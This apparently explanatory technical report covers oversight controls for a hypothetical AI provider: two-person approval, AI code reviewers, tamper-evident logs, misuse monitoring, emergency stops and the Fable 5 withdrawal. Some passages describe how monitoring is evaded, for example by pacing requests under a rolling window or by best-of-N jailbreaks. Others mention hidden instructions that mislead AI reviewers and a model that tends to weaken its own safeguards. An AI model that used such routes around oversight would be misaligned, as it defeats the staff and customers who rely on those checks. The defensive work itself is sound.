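Suppose Halyard grants ten exemptions a month. If they have no end dates, 360 will be in force after three years. If each lasts six months and half are renewed whenever they expire, about 120 will be in force. If attackers have a 2 percent chance each year of taking over any given customer account, they would take over about seven exempt accounts a year without end dates and between two and three with them.

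Halyard lets one person withdraw an exemption at once, because waiting for a second approval would only help a thief. Some other changes that make the rules stricter still need a second approval, because an attacker could otherwise set the classifier's limit to zero, which would block every question and bring the service down.

### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

Human reviewers are slow and get tired of approving routine changes. In May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review of small updates to changes that had already passed. Anthropic described this as an addition to its review process and did not claim that Claude's approval could replace a person's. Because this description dates from May 2025, it is weak evidence of what the company does now.

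An AI reviewer doesn't count as the second party under SLSA's Level 4, because the specification defines a trusted person as a human. If an AI agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to review it. An organization may give a "trusted robot" a lasting exception for explicitly defined tasks, such as updating the outside software a program depends on, as long as no one person can alter the robot's identity or code alone.

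The case against AI reviewers is clearest when an AI also wrote the change. Suppose an agent writes a change to Halyard's gateway, and a second copy of the same model reviews it from a separate account. If the first copy misunderstood how the gateway treats expired exemptions, the second is likely to make the same mistake. A hidden instruction in a file that both copies read could mislead both. And if training has given the model a tendency to weaken its own safeguards, the reviewer has that tendency too. Review by a second copy closely resembles a threat listed in an earlier version of SLSA, in which people approve their own changes through a second account. That version requires organizations to match every account to a different person.

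Defenders of AI reviewers can reply that a reviewer's independence depends on what has gone wrong. If a thief has taken over a human author's laptop, an AI reviewer on another system is unaffected, while a colleague's laptop may be controlled by the same management program. Reviewing is also a different task from writing. A fresh copy of the model hasn't followed the reasoning that led to the mistake, and it will read the 400th line as carefully as the first. Human colleagues share blind spots too, especially if they trained each other.

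Both sides have a point, and an invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a human reviewer misses 20 of every 100 dangerous faults. The AI reviewer misses 10 of every 100 that people write, but 50 of every 100 that its own model writes. The human reviewer's misses are unrelated to the AI's.

| Who reviews changes written by the same model | Faults that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
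| A person | 20 |
| The AI | 50 |
| Both | 10 |
| Both, but the person relies on the AI and misses 40 | 20 |

The AI is better than a person at reviewing human work here, but worse at reviewing its own. Adding it as an extra reviewer halves the number of faults that get through, though the gain disappears if the human reviewer starts to trust it. Halyard therefore shows its reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own.

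If an AI reviewer uses a model that is on sale, an attacker can also buy access to the model and rewrite his change until it passes, which he can't do with Halyard's staff. He may also target the reviewer's instructions, since anyone who can edit them can decide what it approves. Halyard avoids using its own model to review changes, because a change to the system prompt could then affect its own reviewer.

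For now, Halyard's AI reviewer can block a change to the serving policy but can't supply the required approval. It may approve corrections to the documentation by itself. It would make sense to let it approve more kinds of changes alone if it did well at finding faults that Halyard planted as a test, including faults written by the same model as the reviewer.

### Who may change the approval rule?

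The approval requirement is itself a setting, so an administrator of the policy repository could switch it off, make a change alone and switch it back on. The repository would then look protected to anyone who inspected its settings later.

SLSA requires rules to be enforced continuously. The repository records which rules were in force when each version arrived, and a version that arrives while a rule is off breaks the record for that rule. Halyard's review system won't sign a policy whose history contains such a break. An attacker would next try to edit the list of what the machines check. SLSA suggests requiring a second person to review changes to that list, and Google similarly treats every edit to a service's authorization policy as a code change that needs review.

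The number of people needed to change an approval rule matters as much as the number of approvers the rule requires. Suppose Halyard requires three people to approve any new system prompt, but lets two people lower that number and two people appoint a new approver. An attacker who controls the right two accounts can lower the requirement to two, or appoint a fake colleague as the third approver. The attacker needs only as many accounts as the smallest of the three numbers, so requiring five people to approve each new prompt would add no protection until Halyard raised the other two numbers.

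In Halyard, the chain of rules about who may change other rules ends at the public key that the machines use to check the serving policy's signature. This key is part of the worker program, so replacing it requires a new version of the worker. The key service won't release the weights to that version until the weight custodian has added it to the key policy with a second person's approval. People who control the serving policy therefore can't replace the public key without help from people who control the weights. The access administrator could undermine this separation by appointing her own candidates on both sides, so a current member of each side has to confirm its new appointments.

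These rules don't restrain a company whose leaders agree on a change. In July 2025, xAI itself told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased, and users accused the chatbot of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). SLSA likewise doesn't cover producers who make harmful software on purpose. Publishing the prompts at least lets users see what the company has decided, if the published text is the one in use. Willison suggested that xAI update its public repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

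## How are logs kept out of reach of the people they record?

Each of Halyard's controls leaves a record. The access service records who requested the weights and who approved the request, the key service records every key it releases, and the policy repository records the author of each change. Halyard has so far kept all these records in one log store, together with customers' questions. An intruder with a single stolen account could read the questions and also erase the records of the intrusion or change them to name a colleague.

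### Three kinds of record

Halyard splits the store according to what each record describes.

| Record | Who needs to read it | Who must be kept away | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative actions, such as new roles, restarts and policy changes | Security staff, auditors, the incident lead during an incident | Anyone who administers the serving system may not alter or delete it | Six years |
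| Access to weights and keys | Security staff, auditors | The weight custodian and the platform operator may not alter or delete it | Six years |
| Prompts and answers | Automated misuse monitoring, and a few approved reviewers when it flags something | Everyone else may not read it, including the log custodian | 30 days |

Platform operators can do little harm by reading the log of their own restarts, but they could hide an attack by deleting an entry. For logs of prompts and answers, the main danger is unauthorized reading, since a law firm's questions can reveal a merger before the companies announce it.

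According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps its Activity Feed, a record of events in a customer's organization, for six years. By default it doesn't keep the prompts and answers that pass through its API, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days of retention.

Prompts easily end up in logs that are kept for six years and that auditors search freely, for example when an engineer looking for a fault prints the whole request into an error message. Halyard's programs therefore log only fixed fields about each request, such as the time, the account and an error code.

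### Adding entries without reading or deleting them

Halyard's programs can't read back the entries they add to the log store. They must not be able to delete entries either, but in many storage services, permission to write a file includes permission to overwrite an existing file of the same name. An intruder in the gateway could then blank out yesterday's entries without permission to delete. To prevent this, Halyard puts a small program called the collector in front of the store. The collector numbers each entry, adds the time and saves it under a new name. No other program can write to the store.

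The log store is in a separate cloud account with its own sign-in system and staff list. The head of internal audit, who has no other role in serving the model, appoints the staff. Neither the platform operator nor the access administrator can do so.

The log custodian could still delete entries herself. A retention lock prevents a file from being altered or deleted before a set date. Amazon's storage service has a weaker lock, which people with a special permission can lift, and a stricter one that even the account owner cannot lift. Halyard uses the stricter lock for its administrative and key records. Someone could still get around it by closing the cloud account, which deletes the files, or by destroying the encryption key, which makes them unreadable. Halyard requires two people for either action, and the log custodian cannot be one of them.

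The strict lock also preserves mistakes. If a program writes a customer's password into the log, Halyard can't remove it for six years and has to ask the customer to change the password.

NIST control AU-9 requires organizations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen staff when they detect any of these. The enhancement AU-9(4) lets only a chosen subset of privileged users manage audit logging. NIST's reason, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, is that administrators who are subject to an audit could make it unreliable by inhibiting the logging or modifying the records.

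NIST includes AU-9(4), which limits who can manage logs, in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. According to Open Security Architecture's list of enhancements, NIST calls for cryptographic protection and storage on a physically separate system only in the high-impact baseline. A company that follows only the moderate baseline could therefore restrict log management to a few people but still keep logs on the machines whose activity they record. An intruder who took over one of those machines could then tamper with its logs without being an authorized log manager.

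### Two intrusions and their logs

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached a genuine website. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false ones, including one for Google. The security company Fox-IT, which investigated for the Dutch government, found that DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the same servers the intruder took over, and that someone had tampered with them. Fox-IT could use the remaining entries as clues to what the intruder had done, but it couldn't conclude that nothing had happened just because it found no suspicious entry.

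In June 2023, the US State Department detected that Storm-0558 was reading its mail with tokens forged using a stolen Microsoft signing key. Microsoft's software accepted the tokens as genuine, so there was no failed login to notice. But a separate log recorded each time someone opened a message, and the department had written a rule that raised an alarm when the pattern looked unusual. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium service, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board, so customers with cheaper contracts could not have written the same rule. In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would give customers more logs at no extra cost.

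### Hash chains

A separate store protects the logs from Halyard's operators, but an auditor still has to trust whoever runs the store. A hash function reduces the trust required. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a text of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the collector calculates a new hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

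h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. If someone alters entry 500, h_500 changes, which changes h_501 and every later hash.

The chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole store, because he can alter entry 500 and then recalculate every hash after it. A computer that calculates five million hashes a second can rebuild a chain of a billion entries in under four minutes. Halyard therefore sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every minute. A forger can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent, but if he changes an older entry, the chain will no longer match the hash the auditor already has.

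NIST's example of cryptographic protection is a signed hash, which anyone with the public key can check. A signature stops outsiders from forging a chain, but the log custodian can sign a rewritten chain if she holds the signing key, so Halyard relies more on the auditor's copy.

Checking a single old entry against the chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that the latest hash covers entry 500, the auditor needs the hash before that entry and every entry after it. Halyard can reduce the data by chaining hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves, but for a log of 2^30 entries (about a billion), those hashes still total about 34 gigabytes.

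### Merkle trees

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the DigiNotar intrusion, is a system of public logs that list website certificates. Browsers such as Chrome reject a certificate that lacks signed receipts from these logs, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, joins neighboring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash remains, called the root. Suppose Halyard's log has eight entries, and the auditor, who has the root, wants proof that entry 3 is included. The log supplies three hashes, which cover entry 4, entries 1 and 2 together, and entries 5 to 8 together.

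1. The auditor hashes entry 3, joins the result to the hash of entry 4, and hashes the pair. This gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. She joins the hash for entries 1 and 2 to that result and hashes again, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. She joins this to the hash for entries 5 to 8 and hashes once more.

If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log. To pass off a false entry, a forger would have to find another text with a matching hash.

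Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) entries, a proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, instead of the chain's 34 gigabytes. A similar proof shows that a new root covers all the entries under an old root, in the same order, with additions only at the end. For a log of this size, it needs at most 31 hashes. An auditor can keep yesterday's root and ask for this proof today to check whether anyone has changed the entries that root covers.

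A dishonest log custodian might keep two trees, each of which would pass every test, and show one to the auditor and the other to Halyard's directors. The auditor and the directors can discover this only by comparing the roots they receive, so Halyard sends both the same root and has them compare it directly.

Proofs can also leak the contents of other entries. The proof for entry 3 contains the hash of entry 4, and if entry 4 has only a few plausible values, the recipient can hash each one until it finds a match. Halyard adds a random number to every entry before hashing it, which makes guessing impractical.

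### Events that nobody logged

An auditor can use a Merkle tree to check that an entry is in the log and hasn't changed since it was added, but not that the entry was true to begin with or that the log includes everything that happened. If an intruder copies the weights from a worker's memory and no program records it, the log will still pass the auditor's check.

Halyard looks for missing events by comparing records from different programs. If the key service records 41 key releases on Tuesday and the control plane records 40 worker starts, either someone obtained a key without starting a worker in the ordinary way, or one program failed to log an event. If a worker has answered more questions than the gateway forwarded, some of them came from another source. Copying weights from memory would not create such a mismatch, but moving them out would show up in the network's count of outgoing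 data, if Halyard keeps one.

An attacker may instead switch off logging before starting. NIST includes log settings in the audit information that needs protection, and Halyard requires a second person's approval to change them. Halyard's programs also number their log entries and send the latest number to the log store every 30 seconds. A missed message or a gap in the numbering raises an alarm.

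An intruder who has taken over the program can keep sending the signals while leaving out entries about himself. Both the program that makes a request and the service that grants it should therefore record it. A compromised worker can omit from its own log that it received a key, but the key service has already logged the release. This protection fails when requests can bypass the logging service, as commands sent through a Kubernetes machine's proxy interface do.

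### Lost entries, and whether to stop

Logs can also have gaps that no attacker caused. Microsoft told customers that a fault in its monitoring software had left their security logs incomplete for more than two weeks in September 2024. A customer who searched those logs could have missed an intruder because the entries never arrived.

Heavy load can also cause log entries to be lost, and an attacker can create it. Suppose Halyard's gateway produces one megabyte of log entries a second and can hold ten gigabytes locally while the log store is unreachable. The local space fills in about two hours and 45 minutes, or in 200 seconds if an attacker floods the gateway with 50 times the usual traffic. Halyard therefore gives administrative and key records their own queue, which customers' traffic can't fill. When the gateway has to drop entries, it records how many.

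NIST control AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails and leaves each organization to choose what else to do, with options ranging from overwriting the oldest records to shutting down the system. Neither extreme suits Halyard. If the whole service stops whenever logging fails, anyone who can break the log store can also stop the service. If the service keeps running without logs, an attacker could break the log store first and then steal the weights unrecorded.

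At Halyard, the key service releases no key, and the access service grants no access to the weights, until the log store confirms that it has saved the entry. Policy changes wait for the same confirmation. These actions are rare, and an hour's delay usually does little harm. Workers already running continue to answer questions as long as the gateway can store entries locally. Halyard can't start new workers during a log failure, however, even if traffic is rising, so customers may get slower answers. The emergency stop is exempt, because a dangerous service should be halted even if the action can't be logged.

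### Prompts as a target

The surest way to protect prompts is not to keep them. Under zero data retention, a provider discards each prompt and answer after analyzing them. Many banks and other regulated businesses want this arrangement. Even under these agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

If Halyard keeps prompts for 30 days, it has to delete them afterward without breaking the Merkle tree. It stores the prompts separately, encrypts each day's prompts with a different key, and puts only their hashes in the tree. It destroys each key after 30 days, which makes that day's prompts unreadable, even in forgotten backups. The hashes remain in the tree, so the proofs still work.

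Without stored logs, a provider can't detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will get an answer. A classifier that processes each question separately and keeps no record of it can't link the variations. A stolen customer key causes the same problem, because each of the thief's requests may look ordinary.

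Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including for many customers who previously had zero retention. It can keep flagged conversations for up to two years. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers "cannot suppress or modify".

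Customers objected to the rule. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected it to be unpopular and had acknowledged that it could hurt the business. Regulated companies would have had to rewrite contracts and tell their own customers that another party held their data.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced on September 1, 2026 an arrangement in which customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logging. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send their findings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee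 has to review them.

A public beta opened on November 23. The 30-day requirement still applies, but the customer stores the data. According to Metz, the cloud service runs software supplied by Anthropic that scans the stored data from time to time. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations (Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*), but none of the prompts or answers. Anthropic also gets an alert, but no access to the content.

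The design removes a large store of many companies' prompts from Anthropic's control, so an intruder at Anthropic would have much less to steal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that customers now have to staff the queue of alerts themselves. The article also notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, which affects how slowly an attacker must work to avoid an alert. If an alert requires 100 suspicious requests within 30 days, an attacker can send 300 without triggering it by spreading them over a little more than three months.

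It is unclear how much a customer's investigators can see. Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's staff can't directly read the sealed data. Both may be right if the customer keeps ordinary copies of its conversations elsewhere and looks up the identifiers there.

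A more serious weakness is that the customer now holds the evidence about its own conduct. Encryption stops people from reading the stored conversations but not from deleting them. An employee who misuses the model and also administers the company's cloud storage might delete the record before the next scan, as might a thief using that employee's account. Anthropic would have no copy from which to recover the content. A careful customer would put the store in a separate account under a retention lock, as Halyard does with its logs. That wouldn't help if the customer's management were behind the misuse, and Anthropic would have only its alert as evidence.

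OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. The content stays with the customer, or on OpenAI's machines under keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that the company has given few details about how it will handle false alarms. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant conversations, so a wrongly suspected company may have to give up some privacy to show that it did nothing wrong. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design feasible but expects verification to be the hard part. He thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

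## Who can stop the service, and who can restart it?

One person can order Halyard's emergency stop, but raising a classifier threshold requires two people. The incident lead can stop the service but can't restart it.

### Five ways to stop a model

Halyard can cut off its model at several points between the customer and the power supply. The table starts with the method that is easiest to undo.

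| Method | Permission needed | How soon it works | How Halyard undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one customer | Add an entry to the gateway's block list | Seconds | Delete the entry |
| Disable one model version | Change the gateway's routing | About a minute | Restore the route, which takes minutes if the workers kept the weights loaded |
| Revoke service identities | Edit the issuer's registration entries | Up to ten minutes, when the last tokens expire | Register the programs again and restart those that failed |
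| Withdraw the decryption key | Suspend a version in the key policy | At once for new workers, never for running ones | Reinstate the version and reload the weights |
| Cut the power | Enter the data center and open the breakers | Seconds, once someone is there | Repair the storage and restart everything, which can take hours |

The order by speed is different. Blocking a customer is still the fastest and disabling a version comes next, but cutting the power is quicker than revoking identities if someone is already standing beside the breakers. Withdrawing the key comes last, because running workers keep the decrypted weights in memory and don't need the key again, so someone also has to shut them down. Halyard could program each worker to check every few minutes that the key service still authorizes it, and to erase its own memory if not, but an intruder who controlled the worker could remove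 that check.

If someone steals a customer's account, Halyard can block that customer, which works until the thief opens another account. If the model gives dangerous answers to everyone, Halyard has to disable that version. Halyard would cut the power only if an intruder had taken over the control plane and could reverse any order that staff gave through it.

Anyone who cuts the power to stop a service also has to disable the backup batteries and generators. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the supply to a Google data center in the UK. The batteries lasted about seven minutes, and the site lost power only because its generators failed to start (Google Cloud, 2026). Staff restored power to the halls 80 minutes later, but most customers' machines weren't back until six hours and eight minutes after the site went dark, because storage devices that had shut down abruptly needed to recover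 first. The displaced work also overloaded neighboring sites.

### One person to stop, two to restart

If stopping the service requires two people and only one answers a 3 a.m. alarm, the model keeps running. Ordinary approval tools aren't built for such urgent decisions. Microsoft's tool for granting temporary administrator roles gives approvers 24 hours to act, and customers can't shorten that, according to Entradiff's *Passkey registration campaigns are headed for an automatic mid-May–June rollout* (2026), a digest of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

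A mistaken stop costs Halyard some income and interrupts its customers' work, but a mistaken restart can give an intruder a second chance to steal the weights, and Halyard can't undo a theft. Halyard can wait for a second person before restarting because the danger has stopped and waiting only prolongs the outage.

Workers that crash during normal operation still restart automatically. But an emergency stop places a hold in the key service, which then releases no keys until two people lift the hold, so an intruder who controls the deployer can't restart the workers.

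1. The platform operator writes down what caused the stop and attaches the evidence.
2. A security reviewer who had no part in the stop compares this account with the logs, and confirms that staff have replaced every credential involved.
3. Both approve one named version, which must still be in the key policy.
4. The deployer starts a few workers, and the rest follow in batches.

When nobody can find the cause, the sales staff will press for a restart, and the reviewer will find it hard to refuse for a week based only on a suspicion. In that case, Halyard allows a restart after 24 hours, but only on rebuilt machines with new credentials and the suspected feature switched off.

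The case for letting one person stop the service alone depends on the stop being reversible. Destroying the only copy of a decryption key would stop the service permanently, so Halyard requires two people and a week's delay for that. Even a reversible stop can do harm if a hospital relies on the model. Halyard tells such customers to keep a way of working without the model, though this is harder to do in practice than to require in a contract.

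### When the stop is the attack

If one person can stop the service alone, so can anyone who steals that person's account. With five such people, attackers have about a 10 percent chance each year of getting an account that can shut Halyard down, under the assumptions used earlier for the weights. A competitor or an extortionist might want to cause such an outage.

Many permissions besides the stop button can cause an outage, so removing the button wouldn't solve the problem. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models overloaded the filter. Customers of Google's cloud service got errors for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud.

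Halyard can still make the power to stop the service less useful to a thief. The incident lead's everyday account can only block customers and disable individual versions, which is enough for most incidents. To halt everything, she needs a separate hardware key, which a thief who controls her laptop doesn't get. The key opens a page with a single button and can't be used to read logs, restart workers or change a policy.

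The everyday account can also block only 20 customers an hour, so a thief using it would need about six weeks to block all 20,000 one at a time. But if an attacker is using 400 stolen customer accounts, the incident lead would need 20 hours to block them all, so she has to disable the version those accounts are using. The rate limit must never apply to the full stop, because an emergency might require two full stops in an hour.

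Every full stop of the service sends an alarm to all five people who hold a stop key. Before restarting the service, Halyard replaces the key used to stop it, so that anyone who has stolen that key can't use it to stop the service again.

### Google's off-switch on June 12, 2025

Google already had an off-switch for the fault that took down much of its cloud, but it needed 40 minutes to apply it everywhere. The booking-software company Ventrata copied Google's full incident report, which describes the outage almost minute by minute, into *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

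Every request to Google's cloud passes through Service Control, which checks that the caller has permission and hasn't exceeded a quota. On May 29, Google added a new type of quota check. Engineers released the code region by region, but it never ran during the release because it needed a certain kind of policy to trigger it. The code couldn't handle missing data, and Google had no setting to enable it gradually, though it had built in a "red-button" to turn it off.

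At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

| Time since the start | What Google's engineers had done |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Begun to investigate |
| 10 minutes | Found the cause |
| 25 minutes | Prepared the off-switch for release |
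| 40 minutes | Applied it everywhere, after which smaller regions began to recover |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Restored the large region in Iowa |

Finding the cause took 10 minutes, and preparing and deploying the off-switch took another 30. A switch that engineers have to prepare and distribute during an incident is slower than one that each machine already checks for.

The Iowa region took much longer to recover because all of its copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they read from. Google hadn't programmed the copies to wait for random, increasing intervals between retries. Engineers had to limit how many could start at a time and send some of the traffic to other databases.

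AI workers are especially prone to this problem because each must load so much data. Suppose Halyard stops 200 copies of its two-terabyte model, and its weight store can send out 100 gigabits per second. Reloading all 200 takes almost nine hours. If they all start together and share the connection equally, customers get no answers until the nine hours are up. If Halyard starts ten at a time, the first ten are working after 27 minutes. Halyard can avoid reloading by disabling the route and leaving the weights in memory, provided it still trusts the workers.

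Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that it keeps serving requests when one of its checks breaks. This makes sense for quotas, where at worst some customers use more than their share. Halyard's stop order shouldn't fail open. If a gateway ignored a stop order it couldn't read, an attacker could cancel the stop by corrupting the order.

### How long a complete stop takes

Suppose a thief has copied the token that Halyard's gateway uses to send questions to the workers. He can question the model directly, without the classifier, and closing the gateway has no effect on him. The stop is complete when his last answer ends:

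stop time = detection + decision + propagation + remaining token lifetime + unfinished requests

Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every machine that must carry it out, including the token issuer, which then stops giving the thief new tokens. The time left on the thief's current token and the time needed to finish his open requests add up, because he can request a long answer in the last second before the token expires.

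| Stage | Quick case | Slow case | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | 17 min | Google's response in June 2025, and its slower alarm in February 2026 |
| Decision | 5 min | 15 min | The incident lead is at her desk, or asleep |
| Propagation | 1 min | 15 min | Every machine checks for stop orders each minute, or the order spreads as slowly as Google's off-switch |
| Remaining token lifetime | 5 min | 10 min | The average and the maximum for a ten-minute token |
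| Unfinished requests | 1 min | 5 min | A typical answer, and the longest that Halyard allows |
| Total | 14 min | 62 min | |

With one-hour tokens, the totals would be 39 and 112 minutes. Halyard can also skip the last two stages by shutting down the workers immediately, which cuts the totals to 8 and 47 minutes. Honest customers then lose their half-finished answers, and a customer's AI agent might stop after placing an order but before recording it. Halyard accepts this when it suspects an intruder, but lets the workers finish when the fault is less urgent.

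Detection time is the least certain figure. Google's outages were obvious because customers' requests failed, but a thief with a valid token causes no errors. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were inside for about two and a half days, and saving a few minutes on propagation would hardly matter against such an intruder.

At ten gigabits per second, a thief can copy all the weights in 27 minutes, so 62 minutes is too long. With the outgoing cap of ten megabits per second, he can copy less than five gigabytes in 62 minutes, about a quarter of one percent of the model.

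### Emergency accounts that work when nothing else does

On October 4, 2021, Facebook disconnected its own data centers from the internet, and its engineers found that they had also lost their repair tools. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to measure the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centers. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company later told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add, so outsiders don't know what the bug was.

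Facebook's domain name servers, which other computers use to find its services, were still running, but they stopped announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet once they couldn't reach the data centers. Many of Facebook's internal tools relied on those servers. The engineers' separate emergency network was also down, so Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where strong physical security slowed them down.

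Halyard would face the same problem if its stop page used the ordinary staff login. If the login system failed or an attacker controlled it, the incident lead would be locked out when she most needed to get in. Break-glass access is an emergency permission that skips normal approval, raises an alarm and leads to a review afterwards.

In a 2024 version of its advice to customers of Entra ID, its sign-on service, Microsoft recommends at least two emergency access accounts that exist only in its cloud, so that they still work if the customer's own login system fails. The accounts shouldn't be tied to any one person, who might be unreachable. They should also use a different sign-in method from other administrators, so that one failure can't disable both. They should hold the most powerful role permanently, because just-in-time access and usage-based trimming would defeat their purpose. Their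 credentials must never expire or be deleted in an automatic cleanup of unused accounts.

According to Microsoft, companies usually split the password for an emergency account into two or three parts, write the parts on separate sheets of paper and keep them in fireproof safes in different places. Nobody can sign in with the contents of just one safe, so the account has some of the protection of two-party approval without any software.

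The advice has changed since 2024. Microsoft used to let these emergency accounts skip multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. That exemption has ended, according to Practical 365's *Lifeline or Liability*, and Entradiff recorded that the instructions to administrators changed in April 2026 to passwordless sign-in. But Microsoft's workshop guide, *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, still recommends exempting at least one account. A company that follows the older advice could find during an emergency that the password in its safe is no longer enough to sign in.

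Halyard keeps two kinds of emergency credential. The five stop keys can only halt the service, so each holder carries one. The two repair accounts can change almost anything, and each needs a hardware key from one safe and the key's PIN from another. Both work through a small console with its own login and internet provider.

Because a repair account can bypass most of Halyard's other controls, every sign-in to one must raise an alarm. Microsoft shows customers how to set the alert threshold to zero, so that a single sign-in sends emails and text messages to other administrators. The alarm also has to work during an outage. In June 2025, Google couldn't post its first public notice of an outage until about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page had failed too. Some customers lost their monitoring at the same time because it also ran on Google's cloud. Halyard therefore sends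 its alarm through a phone company that has no connection to its cloud provider. After each use of the account, someone who wasn't involved compares the console's record with the written reason and replaces the credentials.

Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days and whenever administrators join, leave or change jobs. Testers warn the monitoring staff, sign in, carry out a real administrative task and update the credentials. Halyard also uses a stop key to halt one small cluster each quarter, since a successful login doesn't prove that the button works. After the power failure in the UK, Google had the site's staff practice the new emergency procedure twice in every shift.

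### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected security partners. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense institute RUSI. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

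Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users. It didn't publish when access ended, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the removal was complete about 24 hours after the directive arrived. Anthropic's other models remained available.

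The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore had to cut off Americans too. A provider can cut off one group of users only if its gateway already records who belongs to that group. If Halyard wants to be able to stop service to one country or one type of customer, it has to collect and verify each customer's country and type in advance.

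The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall, because its tests found that several less capable models could do the same. Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details to compare it with. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a question, an older model answers it.

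On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. 9to5Mac reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide on Anthropic's own services by the afternoon of July 1. Restoring the model took 19 days and required a new safeguard and the government's consent, whereas a single letter had been enough to take it offline within about a day.

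### Legal duties to be able to stop

The Fable 5 order was a command to stop one company's models, and no general US federal law requires AI developers to build an off-switch. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, so that the people who oversee them can stop them in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as elevators.

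A general chat model isn't high-risk in itself. If a customer builds a hiring tool on Halyard's model and sells it, the customer is normally the provider of the high-risk system and has to supply the stop button. That button halts the hiring tool but leaves Halyard's model running for everyone else. Halyard's own emergency stop would also halt the hiring tool, possibly halfway through a list of applicants, so the customer has to plan for Halyard stopping the model.

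The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like Halyard's. Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate a model, as RUSI notes, and Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Act set these powers to start in August 2026. It sets no maximum time for a stop under Article 14, so a provider whose system takes 62 minutes to halt would have to argue that this is fast enough given the harm the system could do.

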